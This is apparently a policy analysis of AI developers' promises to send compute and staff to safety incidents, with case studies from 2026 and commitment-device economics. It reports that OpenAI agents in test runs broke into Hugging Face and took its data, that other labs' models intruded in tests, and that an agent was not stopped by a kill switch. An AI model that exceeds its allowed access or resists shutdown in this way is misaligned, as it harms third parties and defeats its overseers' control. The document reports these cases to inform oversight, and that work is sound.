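The table lists the main dates in OpenAI's response. Hugging Face noticed the intruder about a week before OpenAI announced its own role, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July | OpenAI's agents first extract confidential data from Hugging Face |
| About 14 July | Hugging Face detects an intrusion |
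| 19 July | An alert sets off OpenAI's response; about five and a half hours later, responders begin stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, and pauses some work on the model |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning and a hold on its largest planned run |
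| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the largest run |
| 28 September | OpenAI halts the rollout of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI discovered its part in the attack nine days after the first theft of data. For about five days before OpenAI's alert, Hugging Face knew it had an intruder but not whose it was. A promise to send accelerators and staff within 24 hours would have made no difference during that time, because nobody at OpenAI knew they were needed. Faster help would have required better detection, or a way for a victim to ask every likely developer to check its systems.

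The first runs were stopped five and a half hours after the alert. This is the closest any of these cases comes to a measured response time, but it covers only containment. OpenAI has not published a comparable time for assigning extra people or accelerators to the investigation.

OpenAI's first broad measure was to pause the use of its most advanced models in research cluster runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Over the following weeks, its engineers strengthened the isolation of model-written code, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced permanent access rights. OpenAI reported that this took substantial engineering work and greatly hindered frontier research, but did not say how many engineers were involved.

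Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI's own post supports this most clearly for monitoring. Before the attack, its monitors did not cover every training run or every use of a model with tools, and afterwards OpenAI extended them. The accelerators that run the extra monitors add to safety compute, because nobody was monitoring that activity before. However, OpenAI reports the compute used for monitoring only as a proportion of the activity being monitored, so outsiders who don't know the amount of activity can't work out how many accelerators moved.

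By August OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. Its internal tests suggested that Astra, a model that OpenAI says took no part in the Hugging Face attack, might have critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's Preparedness Framework therefore required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. This part of the response followed a rule that OpenAI had already published. A published rule is stronger evidence of future behaviour than a one-off decision, because it should apply again whenever tests give the same result. But OpenAI wrote the rule, ran the tests and judged the results, and the rule doesn't require any particular number of staff or accelerators.

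The delay caused by the incident is hard to isolate because the two causes overlap. On 1 September Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's release had already slipped by some weeks because OpenAI had paused everything after the Hugging Face attack. By OpenAI's own account, however, smaller training runs continued. OpenAI was also holding back Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements, so some of the delay may have had nothing to do with the attack.

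OpenAI kept using the same methods in the autumn. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes pausing internal training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before outside release. The company also cuts entire training clusters off from the internet. These measures may reduce the number of emergencies and the damage they cause, but they don't show how quickly OpenAI could give its responders more staff or compute.

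David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee who worked on safety transparency there for more than three years, has called the company's approach reactive because it fixes problems only once they emerge. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* summarises his essay in *The Atlantic*. Robinson argued that AI companies operate with far less redundancy than industries such as nuclear power, and cited a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an OpenAI agent. The record after Hugging Face partly supports him, because OpenAI rebuilt the isolation of its research systems only after its agents had escaped. The slowdown of Astra is a counterexample, because OpenAI acted on a test result before that model had harmed anyone. His point about redundancy applies most directly to call-up promises, because a company with no spare engineers or accelerators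 has to take them from other work in every emergency. If a kill switch fails, the agent also keeps using its accelerators, so the company can't reassign them.

### Anthropic's delay and staff moves in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced another shift alongside proposals for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the company's measures as first steps towards following the proposed rules voluntarily. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January because it had decided that they needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it could then provide, according to the passage StanislavKrym reproduces. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will extend the delay if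 it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models). Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was now moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders. These people may be more useful in an incident than the product engineers Anthropic reassigned in April. A specialist in reinforcement learning can investigate how a model learned to misbehave, and an inference engineer knows how to run models on many accelerators at once.

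It is unclear how many people this adds to the earlier reassignments. Anthropic had also rotated researchers out of pretraining and reinforcement learning in the spring, and the "dozens" may include some who never went back. The figure of more than 100 refers to moves that were still under way on 30 November. To confirm them, an outsider would need the date each person started the new work and a way to tell whether that person still spent half the week on the old job. Anthropic would also have to disclose how many people worked on safety before the moves. Some pretraining staff may have had less to do because of the delay, in which case the company gave up less work by reassigning them than a reader would assume from the headcount.

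Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It has also built highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. These clusters are meant to prevent theft, but they might also shorten the response to a future incident. In August, OpenAI's safety jobs had to wait while engineers moved them into secure environments. A developer that already has such environments could skip much of that step, but only if the environments have spare capacity and responders have permission to use them.

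Under one of its new measures, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. During those two weeks, staff may still use the model for security, alignment and safety work once the company has cleared it for internal use. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic describes the waiting period as experimental. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

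Access to a new model is an in-kind resource that could be valuable in an incident, since Anthropic already uses its own models to search transcripts and look for security flaws. The rule has a trigger and a duration, which the company's staff moves lack. But the period starts when training ends, whether or not anything has gone wrong, and Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier. The rule also doesn't guarantee safety teams any accelerators to run the model on.

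The announcement is somewhat more believable because it was public. When the commenter wondered whether the delay was a natural gap between training runs, another replied that someone inside Anthropic would expose a sham after such a public statement. That argument is fairly strong for the start of pretraining, which many engineers would notice. It is weaker for the staff moves, because each employee sees only a few colleagues change teams and hardly anyone sees the total.

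The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic commercially. The company had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI. A one-day rise has many possible causes, and the delay may still hurt the company commercially if a competitor gets ahead. But a redirection that a company has months to plan, and that investors seem to accept, is weak evidence of what it would do if it had to take accelerators from paying customers overnight.

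Outsiders with enough access can measure some of what happens inside a developer. Anthropic had invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff, and METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Repeating the review in 2027 might show whether the delay and the staff moves slowed the company down, but METR would also need the reassigned staff's records to determine when they began work.

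Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could in principle look at records of how the company divides its accelerators among projects. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that AI companies are not giving evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect their intellectual property. These records would probably raise the same concern, since a competitor could learn a good deal about a company's plans from them.

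### From planned moves to an emergency

Companies' own accounts are a biased sample of how they respond to requests for resources, because a company has more reason to announce that it moved 150 engineers to security than that it refused a safety team's request. The public learned of OpenAI's flex refusals only because people spoke to a reporter after the team had collapsed. Other companies may have refused similar requests without the public finding out, so outsiders can't work out the success rate by counting successful redirections.

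The sample is also small. It covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, though Google and Meta disclosed in August and September 2026 that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had also been growing fast, and a company's response last year could be a poor guide to its response this year if its compute has doubled or its team has lost its most experienced engineers.

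In three of the four cases, the company chose when to act. Anthropic could start its April effort once it had a plan and its November delay once it had decided on new standards, and OpenAI could spread its 2023 pledge over four years. An incident may begin at night, during a holiday or in the last week of an important training run, when managers would find it much harder to release people and chips. The Hugging Face response began without warning, but OpenAI had not promised any amount of staff or compute beforehand, so it had no deadline to meet.

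Outsiders would learn far more from the next redirection if the developer released its records. Its systems probably log when the old jobs stopped and when the first safety job started. With those logs and similar dates for staff, an outsider could calculate the mobilisation time without relying on the company's summary, though one incident would still be only one observation.

Amodei has written that voluntary commitments by individual companies are not enough, since one company's failure could endanger the public even if its competitors behaved well. He was writing about AI safety in general, but the point also applies to these redirections. Apart from the Astra slowdown, which the Preparedness Framework required, the companies chose to make the 2026 changes. Those changes are good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic can move people and stop training when their leaders want to, but weak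 evidence that either would deliver a stated amount of compute or staff by a stated hour.

| Case | What moved, or was to move | What prompted it | Timing | Where the account comes from | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023–24 | 20% of the compute secured by July 2023, over four years | OpenAI's own research plan | No yearly schedule; the Superalignment team never received close to 20%, according to Kahn's sources | OpenAI; anonymous sources and Leike | Senators asked by letter; no known audit of usage |
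| Anthropic, April 2026 | About 150 product engineers and an unstated number of researchers | The security team's judgement that exposure was growing faster than defences | Began in early April; most teams had finished by early summer; no arrival times | Anthropic | None reported |
| OpenAI, July–September 2026 | Engineering time and extra monitoring, with no totals in OpenAI's August post; some training paused | The Hugging Face attack, then the test results for Astra | First test runs stopped about five and a half hours after the alert; no arrival times for extra resources | OpenAI, with press reports | Outside investigators, including METR staff, studied the attack |
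| Anthropic, November 2026 | Dozens of staff, with more than 100 others moving; pretraining delayed by at least six weeks | A higher standard for the next models; no incident | Delay from November to January; no completion date reported for the staff moves | Amodei's essay, with press reports | Stock-market prospectus disclosed a delay; no check of the staff moves reported |

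## Why a company might not honour the promise, and what would bind it

A developer that promises to send 20,000 accelerators and 60 staff to an incident gives up almost nothing when it makes the promise. By the time someone asks it to deliver, the accelerators are serving customers or training the next model, and the staff have other deadlines. Even a developer that made the promise sincerely may then find that breaking it is in its interest. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the best plan to announce beforehand is no longer the best plan to carry out later.

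### How a sincere promise fails

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer expects a 5% chance of a qualifying incident each year. Honouring the promise in an incident would cost it $100 million in lost revenue and delayed training but save it $40 million by limiting the damage to its own business. The net cost would be $60 million, or an expected $3 million a year. If the promise brings in $10 million a year from cautious customers, the developer gains by making it and may intend to keep it. But once an incident begins, the developer has already earned that year's $10 million and can avoid the full $60 million cost by not redirecting its accelerators.

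*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that the same thing can happen to a government that wants only the public good. One of its examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer nobody to live. If people believed the government would never build dams there, they would stay away. But they expect it to protect any houses already on the plain, so they build houses there, and the government then builds the dams.

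In the paper's two-period model, the government sets policies π₁ and π₂, people respond with decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well society does. People base their first decision partly on the policy they expect later, so x₁ depends on π₂. A government that decides afresh in period 2 takes x₁ as fixed and chooses the π₂ at which

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

The best plan made in advance has a further term on the left-hand side:

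(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

This term measures how the policy people expect in period 2 affects their decisions in period 1. A government choosing policy in period 2 ignores it, because people have already made those decisions. Kydland and Prescott stress that such a government isn't short-sighted, since it takes the whole future into account.

A call-up promise fits this pattern. In period 1, a regulator might allow a risky training run, or an insurer might cover it, because it expects the developer to redirect accelerators if something goes wrong. In period 2, the incident has begun and the developer already has the permission or cover. If the regulator had foreseen a broken promise, it might have refused permission, so the developer could gain from being unable to break its word. The comparison is inexact because a company also has an ordinary conflict of interest. Much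 of the harm from an incident may fall on others, as it did on Hugging Face, and a company that counts only its own losses would promise too little even if it could bind itself perfectly.

Nobody can rely in advance on a decision that a company remains free to change. Developers might still prefer to decide case by case, since they could then do whatever a good rule would have required and adapt when the rule fitted badly. Economists long found a similar argument persuasive in monetary policy. Fischer, an economist at the World Bank, wrote in 1988 that discretion had seemed superior to fixed rules until the 1977 work on time inconsistency.

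The remedy is to give up some of that freedom. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that his limit is $16,000. Saying so achieves little, but he can make the claim true through an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than the house is worth to him. The bet works only if he can't reverse it and the seller can see it. Schelling also notes that companies benefit from the legal "right" to be sued, because a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract.

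### When honouring the promise pays

Let C be the cost of diverting the resources and B the company's own benefit from doing so. Let p be the probability that outsiders detect a broken promise, and F the penalty if they do. A company that keeps its promise ends up with B − C, and one that breaks it has an expected loss of pF. A company that weighs only these amounts will therefore honour the promise when

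**C ≤ B + pF.**

With the invented figures of $100 million for C and $40 million for B, and a 30% chance of detection, the penalty has to be at least (100 − 40) / 0.3, or $200 million. Better verification lowers the penalty needed:

| Probability of detection | Smallest sufficient penalty |
|---|---|
| 10% | $600 million |
| 30% | $200 million |
| 60% | $100 million |
| 90% | About $67 million |
| 100% | $60 million |

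Better verification reduces the necessary penalty most when p is low. Raising p from 10% to 30% cuts the penalty by $400 million, while raising it from 90% to 100% cuts the penalty by less than $7 million. So an outsider who can verify very little should probably try to verify more before asking for a larger fine.

Verifiers can also wrongly accuse a company that kept its promise. If this happens with probability q, the company risks the penalty even when it complies, so the penalty encourages compliance only to the extent that p exceeds q. The condition becomes C ≤ B + (p − q)F. With p at 30% and q at 10%, the penalty has to be $300 million, rather than the $200 million needed if q were zero. Ambiguous records, such as job logs that don't show which work was for safety, could both reduce p and increase q.

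F includes lost business and reputation as well as fines. If customers who discovered the breach withdrew the $10 million a year for ten years, the company would lose $100 million, half of what the example requires. California's $1 million fine would add little. Even if the fine were certain and keeping the invented promise cost only $13.4 million, the value of its accelerator time, the fine would change the decision only for a company whose benefit from keeping it was between $12.4 million and $13.4 million.

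In some incidents B exceeds C and no penalty is necessary. OpenAI held back training after the Hugging Face attack without having promised to, which suggests it expected to gain from doing so, or at least to avoid worse losses. Incidents that mostly hurt outsiders and that few people know about are harder, because B is small and p may be too. B is also hard to estimate on the first day, when nobody knows how far the harm will spread, whereas managers can see immediately which training run they would have to stop.

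### Seven ways to bind a company

The table lists mechanisms that could make a call-up promise harder to break. The times are rough estimates based on who would have to act in each case.

| Device | Who could undo it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Physically separate reserve | The company's executives | Days or weeks, while engineers connect it to other clusters |
| Automatic preemption rights | An administrator of the job scheduler | Minutes |
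| Authority given to a named officer | The chief executive or the board | Within a day |
| Contract with an outside holder | The company and the holder, if both agree | Days |
| Bond | The company and the holder by agreement, or a court | Days by agreement; months or years in court |
| Published target | The company | As soon as it publishes a new version |
| Legal duty | The legislature; in practice also the enforcing agency, by not acting | Months or years to repeal; immediately if nobody enforces it |

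**A separate reserve** makes C small on the day of an incident, because the accelerators aren't earning anything, but the company has to pay for them all year. Keeping 20,000 accelerators idle costs about $350 million a year at an assumed $2 per accelerator-hour, 26 times the cost of using them for a 14-day response. The temptation to divert them therefore comes between incidents, when a team short of compute can see thousands of unused chips. Schelling suggests that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make it useless to their militaries. A developer could similarly connect the reserve's chips with links too slow to train a large model. It would then have less reason to divert the reserve, but it also couldn't use the reserve to retrain a model after an incident.

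**Automatic preemption** avoids most of that cost. When a responder requests accelerators, the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to them, stops lower-priority jobs without a manager's approval. No manager can then refuse the request the way OpenAI's managers refused the Superalignment team's requests for flex compute. But an administrator could change the priorities shortly before or during an incident. Schelling mentions trucks with signs announcing that the driver cannot control the alarm and lock. The equivalent for a scheduler might be a setting that nobody can change without a second key held by an outsider, or at least a system that automatically notifies that outsider of every change.

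**A named officer** can decide quickly and has no training schedule to protect, but still works for people who have one. Schelling's example of an effective agent is a buyer who can't offer more because the board has set a maximum price and can't meet again for several months. An officer whose powers come from the board, and whom the chief executive can't dismiss alone, would have some of this protection. It would be weaker than the buyer's, because most boards can meet by telephone the same evening and change the officer's instructions.

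**An outside holder**, such as a cloud computing company, could keep the accelerators and release them only to people responding to an incident. But the developer could pay the holder to let it use them for training. Schelling describes the same weakness in the case of a house buyer who bets a third party that he won't pay more than a set price. The seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Schelling suggests betting with several people, so that releasing the buyer becomes too expensive, or using an institution whose business depends on never renegotiating. A regulator's right to veto any change to the contract would serve the same purpose. The holder's machines would also have to be secure enough for unreleased models, which a developer may be unwilling to entrust to anyone else.

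**A bond** is money that the company hands over in advance and loses if it breaks the promise. It addresses another problem that Schelling raises, which is that a contractor with no assets can't make a convincing promise because it couldn't pay damages. Large AI companies have plenty of assets, but claims from the victims of a catastrophe might exhaust them. If a $200 million bond earns nothing and the company could have earned 5% elsewhere, the bond costs it $10 million a year. Doubling the chance of detection would halve both the bond needed and its yearly cost. Some electricity markets similarly charge penalties to power stations that fail to deliver capacity they were paid to keep ready. Someone still has to decide whether the company missed the deadline, and with $200 million at stake the company would probably dispute a decision against it.

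**A legal duty** is the hardest of the seven for a company to remove by itself. But if a legislature writes "20,000 accelerators" into law, that number may mean little in three years, as chips get faster and fleets grow. An article in Lawfare makes the general point that AI companies usually know more than regulators, and that the technology may have moved on by the time a rule takes effect. A percentage of the fleet would stay meaningful for longer than a fixed number, but the regulator would have to know the size of the fleet.

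Preemption rights that an outsider can monitor, backed by a bond, seem the most promising combination, because the rights make the promise easier to keep and the bond makes it more expensive to break. But neither takes effect if the company never declares an incident. Schelling warned that when a threat's limits are vague, both sides will want to avoid finding that someone has crossed them, since enforcement hurts both. A regulator might be as reluctant as the developer to declare an incident if it would then have to confiscate a bond from a major employer. The trigger should therefore be something both can observe, such as an unresolved alert of a certain severity.

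Schelling also recommends dividing a large promise into smaller ones. A developer might send 500 accelerators for any serious alert that it can't explain within a day, 5,000 for a confirmed escape, and all 20,000 only for continuing harm outside the company. The small calls would happen more often and cost less to honour, so outsiders would gradually learn whether the developer keeps its word. The penalty could also be proportional to the shortfall. A $200 million penalty spread over the 6.72 million accelerator-hours in the invented promise is about $30 for each missing hour, so a company that sent 19,000 accelerators would owe much less than one that sent none.

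### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

A company can withdraw a published target on its own, and Anthropic withdrew its most important one. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards as its models became more capable. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Like a call-up promise, this pledge would have been most burdensome for the company when it applied.

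Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that commitment. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says that, acting alone, it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations. Anthropic also sets goals in a published safety roadmap and grades its own progress. These goals are "not hard commitments", and Anthropic may change them, although it says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it failed to meet them.

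Anthropic's main reason was that if one developer paused while competitors continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. In a post on the same day, Anthropic (2026) added that governments had been slow to act and that no company could meet some of the highest safety requirements alone. Its capability thresholds had also proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A call-up promise with a loosely worded trigger could fail for the same reason.

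Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He also accepted that people could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

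Critics can reply that this defence concedes their point, because competition was the most likely reason to want to break the pledge. A pledge that gave way to competition therefore offered the least protection when the public most needed it. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that some other companies' policies have similar exits, which let them reduce their safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones. If several companies have such a clause, one company weakening its safeguards could allow the others to do the same.

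Anthropic's concern about competitors is still reasonable. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, models a race to build human-level AI in which resources that firms spend on speed are unavailable for safety (UChicago News, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*). In the model, when the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. Devices that bind firms can improve the result in some circumstances but not all. But the concern is weaker for a call-up promise than for a pause. Moving a tenth of a fleet for 14 days uses as much computing as the whole fleet does in 1.4 days. A competitor would gain little from that, unless the missing accelerators stopped a training run that needed all of them.

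Anthropic also withdrew its pledge openly. It had considered defining the later safety levels so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Outsiders would have found that much harder to notice than an open withdrawal. OpenAI never withdrew its 20% compute pledge and instead relied on a broad reading of it.

A company can revise its policy quickly even when it does so openly. Anthropic issued four more versions of its policy between 2 April and 8 July 2026. All twelve company policies covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include provisions for updates. A company that put a call-up promise in such a policy could make the promise more durable by requiring several months' notice before any weakening took effect, so that it couldn't drop the promise during the incident that triggered it.

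### Rewards for moving compute

Governments could also pay companies to redirect resources. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of this to address the risk that AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves too quickly to control. The paper responds to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" such research.

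Their first step is to set thresholds for the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks. If a company passed a threshold, it would have incentives to move computing power and skilled people out of that research. Those resources could go to making AI safer, preparing society for new AI capabilities, or serving customers and developing applications. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would write guidelines in advance, including plans for moving researchers and compute while keeping the companies commercially viable.

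A reward R for honouring a promise changes the condition to C ≤ B + R + pF. In the invented example, a reward of $30 million would halve the necessary penalty, from $200 million to $100 million. The report doesn't propose amounts, but suggests that CAISI could subsidise compute for companies' alignment teams, which study how to make models follow human intentions. The government would need good verification for this too, or it might pay for safety work the company was already doing.

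The proposal has two gaps that could prevent it from securing help in an incident. First, a company could respond by moving accelerators from research to paying customers, which might slow a dangerous line of research but wouldn't help an investigation. Second, the Institute for Progress, the think tank that published the report, isn't asking the government or companies to commit to carrying out the guidelines. Passing a threshold would only lead them to consider moving resources. According to the report, most of the value comes from planning beforehand. Such plans could shorten mobilisation and reduce C, but companies could still ignore them.

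### Should outsiders judge the compute or the result?

A fixed reserve may be a poor use of scarce accelerators. The 20,000 idle accelerators could instead run safety research that prevents an incident, and a company with excellent monitoring might contain the harm with 500. A company could also meet a target for inputs by relabelling existing safety work. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that commercial incentives determine how much AI companies are willing to spend on safety, and that outsiders who do similar work usually don't change that amount much. If that is right, a company that must keep a reserve might cut other safety spending to compensate.

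Schelling records an early case of the relabelling problem. In 1950 the US agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that European countries with sound policies would get more aid and the others less. The plan lacked credibility because the agency hadn't fixed what each country would have received otherwise, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. Likewise, without a baseline for compute, nobody can check whether a developer has redirected any to an incident.

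One alternative is to judge companies by outcomes, such as how quickly they contain an incident and how much harm it does, and let them choose the means. Anthropic's revised policy moves partly in this direction. In it, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make strong arguments that their models are safe, in place of fixed safety levels. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment.

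Outcomes are hard to use because outsiders see them only after an incident. If the chance of an incident is 5% a year, they would wait 20 years on average for the first one, and by then people would have been harmed. A single outcome would also be hard to interpret, because it depends on how difficult the incident was as well as how well the company had prepared. Schelling notes that employers often pay salespeople for their sales because they can't observe effort. This works tolerably well when sales come in every week, because luck averages out, but serious AI incidents are too rare for that.

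A promise to deliver usable resources by a deadline lies between the two approaches. The company could choose where the accelerators come from, and an outsider could observe their arrival in a rehearsal. Using the reserve for interruptible work would also avoid most of the waste. Relabelling is harder to prevent, because outsiders would still need a reliable baseline.

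## Measuring safety compute

Compute is harder to count than money, which makes relabelling easy. Dollars are interchangeable, companies can save them, and auditors trace them through ledgers under shared rules. Accelerators differ in speed, memory and links to other chips, and their idle time can't be used later. A developer that reports giving "10% of our compute" to safety hasn't specified the unit, the total or the kind of work, and can choose each to suit itself.

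### Four units, four answers

The simplest unit is the accelerator-hour, which is one chip running for one hour. A developer could also count arithmetic operations, electrical power or the price of renting the chips. These units are not interchangeable when a fleet mixes old and new chips.

Suppose a developer has 200,000 accelerators, half old and half new. A new chip does three times as much arithmetic as an old one, draws 1 kilowatt instead of 0.5, and would rent for $4 an hour instead of $1. The developer has promised 10% of its compute and sends 20,000 chips.

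| Unit | Share of the fleet if it sends old chips | Share if it sends new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator-hours | 10% | 10% |
| Peak arithmetic | 5% | 15% |
| Power | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Rental value | 4% | 16% |

A promise in accelerator-hours would let the developer send its oldest chips and deliver a third of the arithmetic that the newest would provide.

Counting operations corrects for speed, but the count depends on the number format, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the published peak rates of Nvidia's A100, an older accelerator: 19.5 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers with its general-purpose circuits, 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers. A developer could multiply its reported total by 32 just by changing the number format. Total processing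 performance, a measure used for export controls, reduces this problem by multiplying the peak rate by the number of bits, so the A100 scores 4,992 with either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. But this measure still uses the peak rate, and real jobs run below it, often because chips are waiting for data.

Power is easy to meter but a poor guide to how much arithmetic chips do. When Kimpson and his co-authors measured an A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format. Even within one format, the values being multiplied changed the energy per operation by a factor of nearly two. Newer chips may also do more work per watt. In the invented fleet, 20 megawatts would run either 40,000 old chips or 20,000 new ones, and the new ones would do 50% more arithmetic in total.

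Rental value reflects memory and fast links as well as speed, because customers pay for all three. But rental prices change with demand, so a $13 million promise might buy far fewer accelerator-hours during a shortage. A developer that owns its chips would also have to estimate their rental price.

No single unit is adequate, so a call-up promise should probably specify both the number and type of chips and a minimum processing rate in a named number format. For some incident work, a developer could instead promise output, such as the number of transcripts that a named model can review in a day. That would be closer to what responders need, but it would be weak evidence of whether the same chips could retrain a model.

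### A share of what total?

If a developer promises 20% of its current accelerators, as OpenAI did in 2023, they become a smaller share of its fleet as the fleet grows. If the fleet's computing power multiplies by g each year, the promised share after t years is 20% / g^t.

| Assumed yearly growth | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 20% | 13.3% | 8.9% | 5.9% |
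| 2 times | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| **3 times** | **20%** | **6.7%** | **2.2%** | **0.7%** |
| 4 times | 20% | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

The tripling is an assumption, and outsiders would struggle to replace it with a measured rate for a particular developer. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports one of the more thorough public counts, by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them, but it located the facilities for only 15%. This is an estimate of the stock at one time, so it can't be used to check the assumed tripling. The basic conclusion doesn't depend on the exact rate, though, because even at 1.5 times a year the share falls below 6% within three years.

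To measure growth, an outsider would need at least two dated inventories of the same fleet, each listing how many chips of each type it contains. A developer that adds 100,000 chips to an existing 100,000 doubles its chip count, but triples its computing power if the new chips are twice as fast.

The developer can also choose which chips to count in the total. If 120,000 of its 200,000 accelerators serve customers and 80,000 do research, using 20,000 research accelerators for safety takes 10% of the fleet but 25% of research compute. The developer could include or exclude chips that it has ordered but not received, or that it rents for only part of the year. A percentage is therefore of little use to a verifier without an inventory and a rule for which chips it includes.

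### Jobs that serve both safety and capability

A reward model scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning. A better reward model can make the model being trained less likely to deceive its users and better at the tasks customers pay for. OpenAI includes improved reward models among its alignment measures because they can detect and discourage unsafe behaviour. If the company would have trained the same reward model for its product anyway, counting all of the training compute as safety compute would exaggerate how much it had added for safety.

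Interpretability runs, which examine how a model works internally, are easier to defend as safety work. Researchers may use them to look for hidden goals, but the findings might also help them build a more capable model. Monitoring has a clear safety purpose, although a company would also want some monitoring to protect its own systems and catch faults.

The rule for what counts as safety compute can change the measured amount tenfold. Suppose a developer uses a million accelerator-hours in a month, including 20,000 for interpretability research, 60,000 for monitoring and 120,000 for training reward models. Safety's share is 2% if only interpretability research counts, 8% if monitoring is added, and 20% if reward models are added too.

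One possible rule is to count only work that the developer would not have done without a safety reason, but outsiders can't observe what it would have done. Counting by team is easier to check, but the developer could raise its total by moving the reward-model group into the safety department. It might be more practical for the developer to publish the categories beforehand, label each job before it starts, and report mixed jobs separately. The developer could still mislabel jobs, but it couldn't wait until an incident to choose the definition that gave the largest baseline or response.

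### What the 20% monitoring figure measures

OpenAI's 20% estimate for monitoring is relative to the *inference compute being monitored*, and the compute needed for monitoring varies substantially between jobs. In reinforcement learning, a model does inference when it attempts a task, and the developer then uses more compute to adjust the model. OpenAI's wording suggests that the 20% is not measured against this additional compute.

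OpenAI did not say what share of its total compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. At an overhead of 20%, the monitors take up another 2% of the company's accelerators if monitored inference takes up 10%, and another 6% if it takes up 30%. Even if OpenAI used every accelerator for either monitored inference or the monitors, the monitors' share would be 0.2 / 1.2, or 16.7%, so monitoring can't take up 20% of the company's compute.

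Monitoring also complicates a baseline because it shrinks during a pause. A developer that stops inference on 100,000 accelerators no longer needs the roughly 20,000 that monitored it, so its measured safety compute would fall even though it was being more cautious. If it then moved those 20,000 accelerators to the investigation, its total safety compute would be the same as before the pause, even though the investigation had gained accelerators. A verifier should therefore record incident work separately from routine monitoring.

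### Allocated, available and used

A developer has *allocated* compute when it budgets accelerators for a purpose. The accelerators are *available* if responders could start the necessary job on them now, and *used* if that job is running. A safety team might have 20,000 accelerators allocated, 8,000 available and 5,000 used, so the developer needs to specify which number its promise covers.

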